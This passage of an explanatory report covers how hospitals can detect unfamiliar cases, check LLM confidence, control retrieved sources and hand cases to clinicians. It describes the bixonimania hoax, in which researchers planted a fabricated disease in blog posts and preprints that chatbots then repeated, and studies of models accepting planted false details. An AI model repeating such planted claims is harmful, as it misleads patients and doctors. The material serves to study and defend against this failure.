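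The approach depends on new diseases resembling the rare ones used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else" but failed to do so for animals such as hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines.

A related method, outlier exposure, trains the network to spread its percentages evenly when given examples from outside its list. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this improved detection on most tests but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A hospital that adopts such a detector should therefore retest the classifier's diagnoses, especially on images from different scanners.

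### Results on medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues used 14 medical datasets to test 24 detectors that can be added to a finished classifier without retraining it. In one set of tests, the classifier had learned to distinguish brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of people with normal cognition. The detectors had to flag scans with stroke damage or tumours, as well as CT scans and MRI scans of the heart or abdomen. The other tests used tissue samples and videos of surgery. Methods that do best on everyday photographs were often not the best on medical images, so a high rank on a general benchmark is a poor reason to choose a detector.

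*Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results for a detector that combines images with text and trains partly on artificial out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. The table shows the share of OOD cases it caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar ones, with and without the study's improvements.

| Test images | AUROC | OOD cases caught | Caught without the improvements |
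|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases (Skin40) | 73% | 26% | 14% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC-4) | 86% | 44% | 35% |
| Bowel tissue (NCT-CRC) | 91% | 62% | 47% |

The improvements helped in every test, but on Skin40 the detector still missed about three quarters of out-of-distribution cases. The AUROC of 73% may overstate the detector's usefulness because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag far too many familiar patients.

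Published scores can also be wrong because of how researchers build the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose out-of-distribution images included a class from the training data. Detectors lost points for correctly treating that class as familiar. After correction, the AUROC rose from 32.6% to 91.1%.

### Strange cases and wrong answers

The invented hospital asks 950 questions a month about familiar cases, with 10% errors, and 50 about OOD cases, with 80% errors. Suppose it installs a detector that catches 80% of the OOD cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, and that within each group the detector is no more likely to flag a wrong answer than a right one. The average results are:

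| Cases | Flagged | Errors among flagged | Not flagged | Errors among not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 95 | 9.5 | 855 | 85.5 |
| OOD | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| All | 135 | 41.5 | 865 | 93.5 |

Of the 135 flags, only 40 are for OOD cases. The error rate among the answers that doctors see falls only from 13.5% to 10.8%, because most errors were on familiar cases. Even a perfect detector, which flagged all 50 OOD cases and nothing else, would leave an error rate of 10%. If the hospital's detector performed as the study's did on Skin40, the error rate would fall only to 12.8%.

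The detector is still valuable because it reduces errors on OOD cases from 40 to 8. Doctors may be least likely to notice these errors, particularly if the model gives its answers with high confidence. But the detector looks for unusual cases, which the model may diagnose correctly, and it can miss errors on ordinary ones. The familiar cases it flags may be harder than average, in which case it would catch more errors than the table assumes. The hospital can check this in a silent trial.

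It can also combine the detector with a confidence threshold. The threshold in the earlier example left 24 errors in 600 familiar cases and 40 in 50 OOD cases. If the detector then flags 80% of those OOD cases and 10% of the 600 familiar ones, about 30 errors remain in 550 answers, an error rate of 5.4% compared with 9.8% for the threshold alone. The two checks complement each other here because they catch different errors, but doctors now have to handle 450 cases without an answer.

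Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag images of familiar diseases taken on unfamiliar equipment. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier should usually work on images from another hospital, and that training it to be uncertain about them can make it worse. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that medical developers often have too little data to make a classifier robust to such changes, so detecting them may be more useful. A hospital could reasonably flag images from a new scanner until it has tested the classifier on them and found that it remains accurate.

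### Whether detection can be learned

The underlying difficulty is that developers have plenty of familiar cases but do not know what the OOD cases will look like. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case x is OOD depend on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar)

The training data can help estimate the denominator but not the numerator. Some detectors model only the familiar images and flag any image that appears improbable under that model. Li and colleagues found that improving the model can make detection worse, because the model does not estimate the ratio.

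In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when detection can succeed in principle. They call detection learnable if a single method, given enough familiar cases, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar cases under consideration.

No such method exists without restrictions on those combinations. Suppose some familiar patients have a certain shadow on their X-rays. The detector should accept X-rays with this shadow if no unseen disease produces it, but may need to flag them if a common unseen disease often does. The training data are the same in both situations, so no method can learn from them which decision is right.

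The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that detection can also be impossible when familiar and OOD cases never overlap. It shows that detection is possible under some narrower conditions, such as when OOD images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

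Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more optimistic answer by changing the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require a single number of training cases to be enough for every combination, whereas Garov and Chaudhuri let the number depend on the data, which makes detection possible in several more situations. For example, if every OOD case lies at least a known distance from all familiar ones, a detector can accept any new case within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD case, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar cases as the number of training examples grows.

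This answers the claim that detection is hopeless, but it is of limited help to a hospital, which would not know how many training cases are enough. An early case of a rare disease may also look almost exactly like a case of a common one. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that an absence of overlap alone is not enough, even under their weaker definition.

Li and colleagues' objection is narrower. They accept that unfamiliar images can be easy to recognise, but argue that a classifier trained only to separate familiar classes may not learn the features needed to do so. Larger models trained on more varied data do better. But on one difficult test, even a detector trained on images labelled as familiar or unfamiliar scored more than 5 percentage points below a perfect AUROC when it used the features of the largest model they tested. *Decodable but Not Detectable* reports a similar gap between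 the information in a model's features and what ordinary detectors find. However, its corrected benchmark shows that some apparent failures come from flaws in the test and can be removed by fixing it.

### Repeated sampling and token probabilities

A hospital using a commercial LLM usually cannot measure how much a patient's case differs from the training data. Most checks for LLMs examine the answer instead. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 of these checks. Eleven need only the text of the answers. The other 16 need token probabilities or other internal information, so they may not work with a closed commercial model.

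A token-based check combines the probabilities of the tokens in the diagnosis, and the score depends on how it combines them. Ren and colleagues give an example in which a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a name made of five tokens. The first token was uncertain, but the rest were highly predictable once it was written. The average probability was 75%, which hid the initial uncertainty. In an invented version, the first token has a probability of 5% and each of the other four has 95%. The average is 77%, but the product, which is the probability of writing the whole name, is only 4%. However, multiplication tends to give long names lower scores.

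Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of an answer varies. The software samples several answers, groups them by meaning as in the repetition method described earlier, and calculates

H = −Σ p_g log₂ p_g

where p_g is the share of answers in group g. If six of ten answers mean heart attack, three mean a clot in the lung and one means inflammation around the heart, the semantic entropy is 1.3 bits. If all ten mean heart attack, it is zero. This version needs only the answers, while others weight each answer by its token probabilities. The cost is that the model must answer many times, and another model usually has to decide which answers have the same meaning.

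Repeated sampling fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model that strongly favours common diagnoses may keep answering flu. The same could happen with a rare disease that the model barely learned. Byun and colleagues measured confidence by repetition in eight vision–language models and found that it exceeded accuracy in all of them, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 94% confidence but was right only 61% of the time. Rescaling the scores improved their calibration but could not fix a wrong answer that ranked above a right one.

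A check can also work on one dataset and fail on another. Token entropy separated Llama-3.1's right and wrong diagnoses with an AUROC of 76.6% on questions from medical licensing exams, but 50.1%, no better than chance, on artificial conversations between doctors and patients.

### How well the case supports the diagnosis

Ren and colleagues propose comparing the diagnosis with medical references. Their method, MedConf, works in four steps:

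1. The LLM makes a diagnosis.
2. Software retrieves 15 passages about that disease, and the LLM turns them into a list of expected symptoms, ranked by importance.
3. The LLM marks each symptom as supported by the patient's information, missing from it or contradicted by it.
4. The LLM gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 based on these comparisons.

In one example, the model diagnoses appendicitis in a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The fever fits this diagnosis, but several important signs are missing, so the score is only 30. On the artificial conversations, MedConf's AUROC for Llama-3.1 was 12.9 percentage points higher than the average of the 27 other methods.

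The score is useful for deciding whether to ask the patient more questions. It is less suited to finding unseen diseases, because a patient with an unseen disease can match the textbook description of a familiar one. A correct diagnosis in an atypical patient may score badly. Because the method depends on the retrieved passages, sparse or poor references can distort the result.

Another approach uses a second model to score the diagnosis. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, gave a small open model the text of 392 case reports and measured how predictable each suggested diagnosis was as a continuation. Only the second model has to provide token probabilities, so the LLM that made the diagnosis can be closed.

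Correct diagnoses were more predictable than incorrect ones (median perplexity 43 versus 133), but the AUROC was only 66.6%. Within individual lists, correct diagnoses were more predictable than the average wrong one about 90% of the time. This is an easy comparison because a few very unlikely suggestions can considerably raise the average perplexity of the wrong diagnoses. Perplexity did not reliably rank the right diagnosis ahead of its strongest competitor, which is what a doctor would need. It may also be lower for common disease names because they appear more often in ordinary text.

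These LLM studies mostly tested whether a score separates right answers from wrong ones. They did not test whether it separates familiar diseases from those missing from the training data, so good results are not evidence that a check will recognise an OOD patient.

### A set of diagnoses with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Suppose a hospital wants the set to contain the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of patients. It takes 99 past cases (calibration cases) that the system did not train on and records the probability the system gave to the correct diagnosis in each. It then sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as the cut-off for including a diagnosis in the set.

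If the cut-off is 15%, the set for each new patient includes every disease with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient whose probabilities are 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains two diseases. A larger set means the system cannot narrow down the possibilities as far.

The guarantee assumes that the new patient is drawn from the same population as the 99 calibration cases. If so, the probability the system assigns to that patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the top 90, in which case the set includes the correct diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities can make the sets too large to be useful.

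Conformal prediction belongs to a family of methods that Yang and colleagues describe as "distribution-free", meaning that the guarantee doesn't require the data to follow a particular mathematical pattern. New cases must still come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, or at least be interchangeable with them.

Suppose the invented hospital calibrates the method only on familiar cases, and the sets include the right diagnosis for exactly 90% of those. If they never include it for OOD patients, the hit rate across all 1,000 cases falls to 85.5%, and nothing on the screen shows the drop. When the classifier gives 94% to the wrong diagnosis for an unseen disease, the set contains only that diagnosis, which looks like a very certain answer. If the right disease is not on the classifier's list, no cut-off can add it to the set.

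Adding OOD patients to the calibration cases does not fully solve the problem, because the guarantee holds only on average across all patients. If the prediction sets include the right diagnosis for 900 of the 950 familiar cases and none of the 50 OOD cases, the overall hit rate is still 90%.

The hospital can calibrate separately for each disease, but a useful 90% guarantee needs at least nine calibration cases of that disease. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by including the disease in every patient's set. If the hospital knows how its patients have changed, it can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patients, but it cannot do this for a disease it has never seen.

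## Controlling what the system reads

An LLM may be able to look up a disease that its training barely covered, instead of guessing or abstaining. Fetching a current clinical guideline can make up for the missing training data, but if the software fetches a blog post by someone selling eye drops, the model can produce a wrong diagnosis that reads as fluently as a correct one.

### How poor sources reach a diagnosis

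Poor web material can reach a diagnosis through training, through live search, or through a fallback from a curated index to the open web.

Developers train LLMs on web pages, some of which are wrong. Even a small amount of false text can affect a model's answers, particularly on subjects that rarely appear in the rest of the training data. A trained model contains no record of which page each statement came from, so a hospital can't trace a false statement to its source and block that page.

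In live search, software sends a query to a search engine when the user asks a question, then gives the model the top results, so a page posted in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon. The hospital has more control here because it can log the pages the software fetches and limit the sites it may use.

Some systems normally read from a guideline library but search the open web when the library has nothing suitable. Users may overlook this fallback and assume that every answer comes from guidelines.

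LLMs have no built-in signal that the curated material has run out, and neither does ordinary retrieval software. The software typically represents the question and every passage in the library as lists of numbers, q and d, and ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A value close to 1 means that the question and the passage are about similar things. The software then passes on, say, the five passages with the highest values, even if nothing in the library answers the question.

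The developer has to define what "nothing found" means, for example a best similarity below 0.8. This test can miss gaps in the library. Suppose a doctor asks about a child with undiagnosed Canavan disease, and the library has no entry on that disease. The best match might be a passage on another disease of the brain's white matter, with a similarity of 0.84. The software would count the search as a success, although the passage can't lead to the right diagnosis.

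A system falls back on the open web only if a developer has written a rule for it or if the model has a search tool and generates a request to use it. A model that assigns high confidence to a wrong diagnosis may never generate that request. Before buying a system, a hospital should ask which rule applies and whether users can see that an answer came from the open web.

The system may rarely fall back to the web overall but still do so often for OOD cases. Suppose the guideline library covers 940 of the invented hospital's 950 familiar questions each month, but only 20 of the 50 OOD ones. The system then searches the web for the other 40 questions, 30 of which are OOD. OOD cases are 5% of all questions but 75% of web searches. The web may have little reliable material on them either.

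### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 to describe a search term for which little reliable material exists. In *Data Voids* (2019), he and the researcher danah boyd describe how people can exploit these gaps by posting material that ranks high because it has little competition.

A search engine can push a misleading page down the results only if there are better pages to rank above it. A misleading post about asthma will probably rank far down, because hospitals, health services and medical societies have published thousands of pages on the subject. If a term appears on only three pages, all three will be at the top, however bad they are.

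Rare conditions are prone to data voids because they have few patients and few specialists, and general health websites have little reason to cover them. Many also have several names, so a search for one name may miss good material filed under another. Canavan disease, for example, is also called aspartoacylase deficiency. Patients add to the problem by describing symptoms in everyday words that the medical literature doesn't use.

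On a search results page, a reader can see that a term leads only to a blog and two odd papers. A chatbot may summarize those three pages in the same style it would use for asthma, so the user can't see how little there was to find.

### An invented eye disease

In 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who works at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented a disease with her team to see whether chatbots would pick it up. They called it bixonimania and described it as a pink discolouration of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted to show her students how information travels from the web into an LLM.

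The team published two blog posts on the website Medium and two preprints, papers that have not been peer reviewed. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), went online on 26 April. It claimed that the disease occurs in about 1 in 90,000 people and that an AI model could detect it with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and described a trial in which people sat under blue lamps for up to 12 hours a day.

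The team planted many warning signs:

- **The name.** Mania is a psychiatric term. Osmanovic Thunström chose it so that any doctor would realise that no eye condition could have that name, according to To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), a Greek newspaper article whose title means "Do you suffer from bixonimania?"
- **The authors.** The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, does not exist, and his name translates roughly as "lying loser". His university and its city are also fictitious.
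- **The methods.** The second preprint recruited "fifty made-up individuals" and sorted them into skin types such as Q and Z, although the real Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI.
- **The funding.** The money came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

A careful reader would have noticed other errors, whether or not the team intended them as clues. The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. The second preprint cited two papers on bixonimania from 2023, the year before the team invented it.

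Most of these clues were in the body of the papers. The first preprint's abstract reads much like one from a dull but genuine study. Retrieval software often passes on only an abstract or a short extract, so some chatbots may never have received the jokes about funding. Missing the clues is much harder to excuse when a chatbot received the whole paper.

### What the chatbots answered

Chris Stokel-Walker brought the experiment to wide attention in April 2026 with the *Nature* article *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats the early answers from that report, and Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* adds later ones.

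| Time | Chatbot | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft Copilot | An intriguing and relatively rare condition |
| April 2024 | Google Gemini | A condition caused by too much blue light |
| April 2024 | ChatGPT | Told users whether their symptoms might fit bixonimania |
| By April 2026 | Perplexity | An emerging disease |
| By April 2026 | ChatGPT | Probably a made-up or fringe disease |
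| After the *Nature* report | Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT | Not a real disease |

Some of the 2024 answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Gemini also recommended seeing an eye doctor, which is reasonable advice for anyone with persistent eye symptoms.

When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other common causes. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses. The early suggestions were sensible, but a patient who kept asking could have ended up with the false diagnosis.

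### Search or training?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment expecting its material to enter Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use to train LLMs. She also notes that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time.

The earliest answers probably came from live search, judging by their dates. To Vima dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, two weeks before the first preprint went online, so only the blog posts were available. The posts were only weeks old, and developers normally need much longer to train and release a model. Copilot was also part of Microsoft's Bing search engine.

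One AI tool repeated the figure of 1 in 90,000, which almost certainly came from the first preprint. The source of the other answers is less certain, because a chatbot asked directly about an unknown disease can make up a description to fit the question. If the user mentioned blue light, an answer that blamed blue light is weak evidence that the chatbot had read anything about the disease.

By 2025 or 2026, new models could have learned about bixonimania either in training or through search. Asking a model the same question with search on and off would help to separate the two. If the model described the disease accurately only with search on, the answer probably came from the web pages.

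### How much the experiment proves

The experiment shows that a handful of documents can put a false disease into chatbots' answers. It does not establish how often this happens, because it tested one invented disease and did not compare it with equally obscure real ones. That comparison matters because a doctor might want to know about a real new disease described in only two preprints. A good answer would name the disease but make clear how weak the evidence was.

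The incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nevertheless lists the case as an AI incident. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, argues that false health information can cause anxiety or lead people to take the wrong action. That is plausible, but the entry identifies no patient harmed by the answers, and an AI system wrote the entry's explanation.

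Human readers were fooled too. Researchers cited one of the preprints in an article on dark circles around the eyes, which the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published and later retracted. A rule such as "use only peer-reviewed journals" would therefore not have kept bixonimania out. Osmanovic Thunström believes the article's publication made the disease look more credible to LLMs.

Software that counts documents might treat the blog posts, the preprints and the journal article as five sources, but the claim had only one origin. Osmanovic Thunström warns that people could use this kind of misinformation for commercial ends.

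The server that hosted the papers withdrew Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content" on 10 April 2026, 23 months after it went online and three days after the *Nature* report. According to the server's guidance, *Withdrawing Your Preprint*, only editors and advisory board members, not authors, can withdraw a preprint once it is online.

Straight Arrow News then asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes, and none mentioned bixonimania. When the reporter asked whether the symptoms could be bixonimania, all three replied that it was not a real disease. This is an improvement, but news articles about the hoax had filled the data void by then, so a chatbot with search could find the correct answer without being any better at spotting a fake paper.

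ChatGPT's earlier answer, that the disease was probably made up or fringe, is more encouraging because *Nature* obtained it before publishing its report. Perplexity, which is built around web search, was still describing an emerging disease. Two answers are too few to compare the companies, but they show that search did not guarantee a correction.

### Restricting the search to guideline sites

The simplest control is a whitelist, a list of the only websites the software may search. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, using three models from the AI search company Perplexity. They asked the models 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN). Half were factual, and half required applying the guidelines to a patient.

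Each model answered every question four times with access to the open web and four times with access only to the AAN's website and journals. OpenEvidence, a search tool for health professionals that draws on biomedical literature, also answered each question four times. Two neurologists rated all 3,640 answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

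| Model | Correct with open web | Correct with whitelist |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence answered 82% of the questions correctly. It gave the same answer to each question every time, so the result rests on only 130 answers, and its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be between about 75% and 88%. The study shows that an ordinary search product with a whitelist can perform about as well as a specialist one, at least on these questions, but this uncertainty means it doesn't show that the whitelisted Perplexity models are better than OpenEvidence.

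The whitelist was less effective against the worst errors. The neurologists rated an answer inaccurate if it was partly incomplete or had small errors that could mislead, and wrong if it failed to answer properly or was seriously incorrect or potentially harmful. In Sonar, the whitelist cut wrong answers from 12% to roughly 8%, so most of Sonar's 18-point gain came from turning inaccurate answers into correct ones. In the two stronger models, the share of wrong answers hardly changed.

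Masanneck and colleagues also found that when Sonar cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a blog, a news site or a general health portal, the odds of a better rating were half as high. If an answer otherwise has a 70% chance of being correct, its odds are 7 to 3, and halving them lowers the chance to about 54%.

The odds of a correct answer were roughly twice as high when Sonar cited an AAN source, and almost seven times as high when Sonar-Pro did. Neither type of source was significantly associated with accuracy for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, which may be better at ignoring weak material. These comparisons do not prove that the sources caused the difference, because hard questions may lead to both more blog citations and more errors. The comparison with and without the whitelist is stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the sources while keeping the questions the same.

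Answers also became more consistent. The rating changed between repeats for about a third of the questions with Sonar on the open web, but for only 13% with Sonar-Pro and the whitelist. This reduction is useful in itself, because a doctor who asks once cannot see the variation.

The main limitation is that the questions came from the same guidelines that the whitelist allowed, so the answer was almost always on a permitted site. This is the best possible situation for a whitelist. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed to the gains, but they point out that they paraphrased some of the questions, that no model came close to a perfect score, and that OpenEvidence did similarly well without being limited to the AAN.

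But OpenEvidence's index probably included the AAN guidelines too. None of the systems had to answer from a curated source that lacked the answer, so the study can't show whether they would have abstained, used an irrelevant passage or relied on their training. Masanneck and colleagues suggest pairing the AAN questions with European guidelines, which would be a useful next step.

A hospital can test for this more directly by removing the entries on 50 diseases from a copy of its guideline library, asking the system about those diseases, and counting how often it abstains, searches elsewhere or answers anyway. The hospital can also add a document about an invented disease to this private copy and see whether the system repeats its claims, without putting anything false on the public web.

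The test also shows how much the model relies on its training. A whitelist limits which sources the model can search, but it does not remove what the model has already learned. The model can still write a false statement from memory and place a link to a respectable guideline next to it.

### Retracted papers

Curated sources contain errors too. Retraction Watch (2025), a website that tracks withdrawn research, reports that six case reports were retracted after it covered problems with them. One described a young man with ectopia cordis interna, a supposed displacement of the heart, but its authors could not provide documents to support the case. An LLM that learned about the condition from that report could not have checked the patient's records.

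In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) examined how an LLM handles such papers. They chose 217 studies that had attracted wide attention online and had either been retracted or had other serious problems. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of each study 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the studies received fairly high scores.

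The researchers then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive. Some of those may have been right, because journals also retract papers for reasons such as plagiarism, which does not make their claims false. But at least one claim the model endorsed had been known to be false for more than a decade.

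The study used a small model that is now old, and it tested what the model had learned, not what it could look up. Retrieval has an advantage here because software can check a paper's current status before using it. Retraction Watch's database lists more than 60,000 retractions (*Weekend reads*, 2025). It is now part of Crossref, an organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly publications, so software can match papers against the database automatically.

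The check has to run when the user asks the question, or at least frequently. A library that checked papers only when adding them would keep every paper that a journal later retracted. Even a daily check would have let the second bixonimania preprint through for 23 months.

### Citations that do not support the answer

Chatbots used to invent references often, and even a real page may not support the statement that cites it. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, a tool for measuring this second problem. The tool splits an answer into statements, opens the sources the answer cites, and uses an LLM to judge whether they support each statement.

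Seven LLMs answered 800 common medical questions in a test that produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. Doctors who independently assessed a sample reached similar results.

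The two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. Slightly more than half of its answers were fully supported. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only about a third of answers with three statements would be fully supported (0.7³ = 34%), and the share would be lower for longer answers. A hospital might therefore find it worthwhile to withhold the worst answers instead of deleting single sentences from all of them.

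SourceCheckup measures whether an answer matches its source. A statement it marks as unsupported may still be true, because the model may have learned it correctly in training and attached a poor reference. A chatbot that gave the frequency of bixonimania as 1 in 90,000 and cited the first preprint would pass the check even though the figure is false, so somebody still has to judge whether the source should be used.

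### Models that repeat planted falsehoods

Retrieval puts the text it finds in the model's prompt, so it matters how readily a model accepts false statements there. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, using 300 short patient descriptions that each contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They counted a failure whenever the model elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real.

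The six LLMs accepted invented details in 50% to 82% of cases. A warning in the prompt to use only clinically validated information and admit uncertainty lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best model, it fell from 53% to 23%. The warning is worth using because it takes almost no effort to add, but it does not eliminate these errors. A hospital should also check that it does not make the model dismiss real but obscure tests.

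In these cases, the falsehood came from the person asking. Patients do misremember the names of tests and diseases, but a doctor would seldom invent one. In a second study by Omar and colleagues, *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (2026), models accepted false advice in nearly half of the tests when it appeared in a hospital discharge note, but in only about 9% when it came from social media.

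To Vima's article on bixonimania attributes a similar view to Omar, that LLMs are more likely to accept false information when it looks like a medical study than when it looks like a social media post. Taking a medical document more seriously than a stranger's post is usually sensible, but anyone can copy the format, as Osmanovic Thunström's team did. Source checks should therefore cover who published a document and who can confirm it.

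### A procedure for choosing and checking sources

A hospital that wants an LLM to look things up can combine these findings into a sequence of checks. The studies support individual parts of the sequence, but none tested all of it together.

1. **List the allowed sources.** Specialists choose guidelines, reference works and journals for each field. The software should match exact web addresses, because some fraudulent websites imitate real journals. Retraction Watch keeps a list of more than 300 such hijacked titles.
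2. **Search under every name.** The software looks for the disease's synonyms as well as the name in the question. Otherwise it may report a gap where the library has a good entry under another name.
3. **Rank by type of evidence.** Current guidelines and systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, normally come before single studies. Case reports and preprints come last. Documents that all rely on the same original claim should count as one source.
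4. **Check status and date.** The software removes retracted papers, withdrawn preprints and guidelines that a newer edition has replaced. It shows the date of everything that remains.
5. **Check each claim.** Every statement about the diagnosis must have a passage that supports it. The check should use the full document where possible, because an abstract may leave out important warnings.
6. **Abstain if the evidence is inadequate.** The system names the sources it searched and explains that it found no adequate support. It should not fill the gap from memory.

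For bixonimania, the list of allowed sources would have excluded the blog posts and the preprints, but possibly not the article in *Cureus*. The retraction check would have removed that article only after the journal retracted it. The ranking step could have caught it earlier, because tracing its reference would have led back to the preprint. The claim check would not have helped, because the preprint did describe the disease.

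An LLM can carry out some of these checks, but it can make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. The retraction and date checks are safer as ordinary database lookups. A librarian or doctor can regularly compare a sample of answers with their sources to see whether the automatic claim check is reliable.

### What a closed list misses

A closed list of sources does the most harm in the cases that most need retrieval. A new disease appears in early reports and preprints before anyone has written a guideline. In January 2020, a system that could read only established guidelines would have found nothing on COVID-19, although doctors had already begun to publish descriptions of the first patients. For very rare diseases, a few case reports may be the only evidence, and a rule that excludes case reports would then leave the system with nothing to read about the disease.

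Letting the system search the whole web can do more harm than good. Suppose the invented hospital's system uses the web to answer the 40 questions that its library cannot, and gets 16 diagnoses right. If a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as a right one does good, the patients would have been better off if the system had abstained, because the 24 errors outweigh the 16 correct diagnoses. If an error does nine times as much harm, the system would have to get 36 of the 40 right for the benefit to equal the harm. The hospital should therefore measure accuracy on these questions separately.

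A middle course between a closed list and the open web is to let the system search case reports and preprints when the main library has nothing adequate. The system shows them to the doctor as a reading list, with their dates and status, and doesn't offer a diagnosis. The doctor then learns of a possible new disease and can see if the only evidence is two papers by the same group.

This approach suits a hospital better than a consumer chatbot. A patient at home may not know what a preprint is or how to judge one, so it is safer to tell them that the system found no reliable explanation and that a doctor should examine their eyes.

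Masanneck and colleagues propose a more flexible design, in which a separate program chooses the allowed sites for each question based on the medical field and the type of user. They did not build or test it. If the program chose the wrong field, it would block the right guideline, and the field may be unclear in an OOD case. Until someone tests such a design, a hospital can use a fixed list of sites and have a librarian review the unanswered questions each month to decide which sources to add.

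## Handing cases to a clinician and making the human check work

Each month, the invented hospital's detector flags 135 of 1,000 cases, and the software withholds its answers to them. Clinicians see its answers to the other 865, about 94 of which are wrong. They therefore have to diagnose the flagged patients without the system's help and notice the wrong answers among the rest.

### Deciding who takes over

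Each flagged case needs a named recipient. If the flag only appears in the patient's record, every doctor on the ward may assume that someone else will deal with it. The right person depends on the reason for the flag. Any radiologist can read an X-ray from a scanner that is new to the software, but a patient with a possible rare disease needs a specialist who may have seen it before. RadLE's third index gives models credit for passing on uncertain cases, but this helps the patient only if the recipient is more likely than the model to diagnose the disease correctly.

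The deadline should depend on the most dangerous diagnosis that fits the symptoms. Using the system's estimate of urgency would mean trusting an answer that the hospital has just decided to withhold. If each flagged case takes 20 minutes of staff time, 135 cases a month take 45 hours. A department with only 30 hours to spare can handle 90 of them, so it has to decide in advance which cases can wait.

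The hospital must also choose whether the doctor sees the withheld answer. Seeing it first can steer the doctor towards a wrong diagnosis, but may also suggest a disease the doctor had not considered. One compromise is to reveal the answer after the doctor has recorded a diagnosis.

### Software that learns when to defer

Software can learn from past cases when a clinician is likely to do better than the system. An early example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score s, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis. It then works out who was right more often at each level of the score, and defers when

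P(clinician right | s) > P(system right | s)

In this invented example, s is the system's score for cancer:

| Score for cancer | System right | Clinicians right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 98% | 96% | System |
| 20–70% | 65% | 82% | Clinician |
| 70–100% | 93% | 90% | System |

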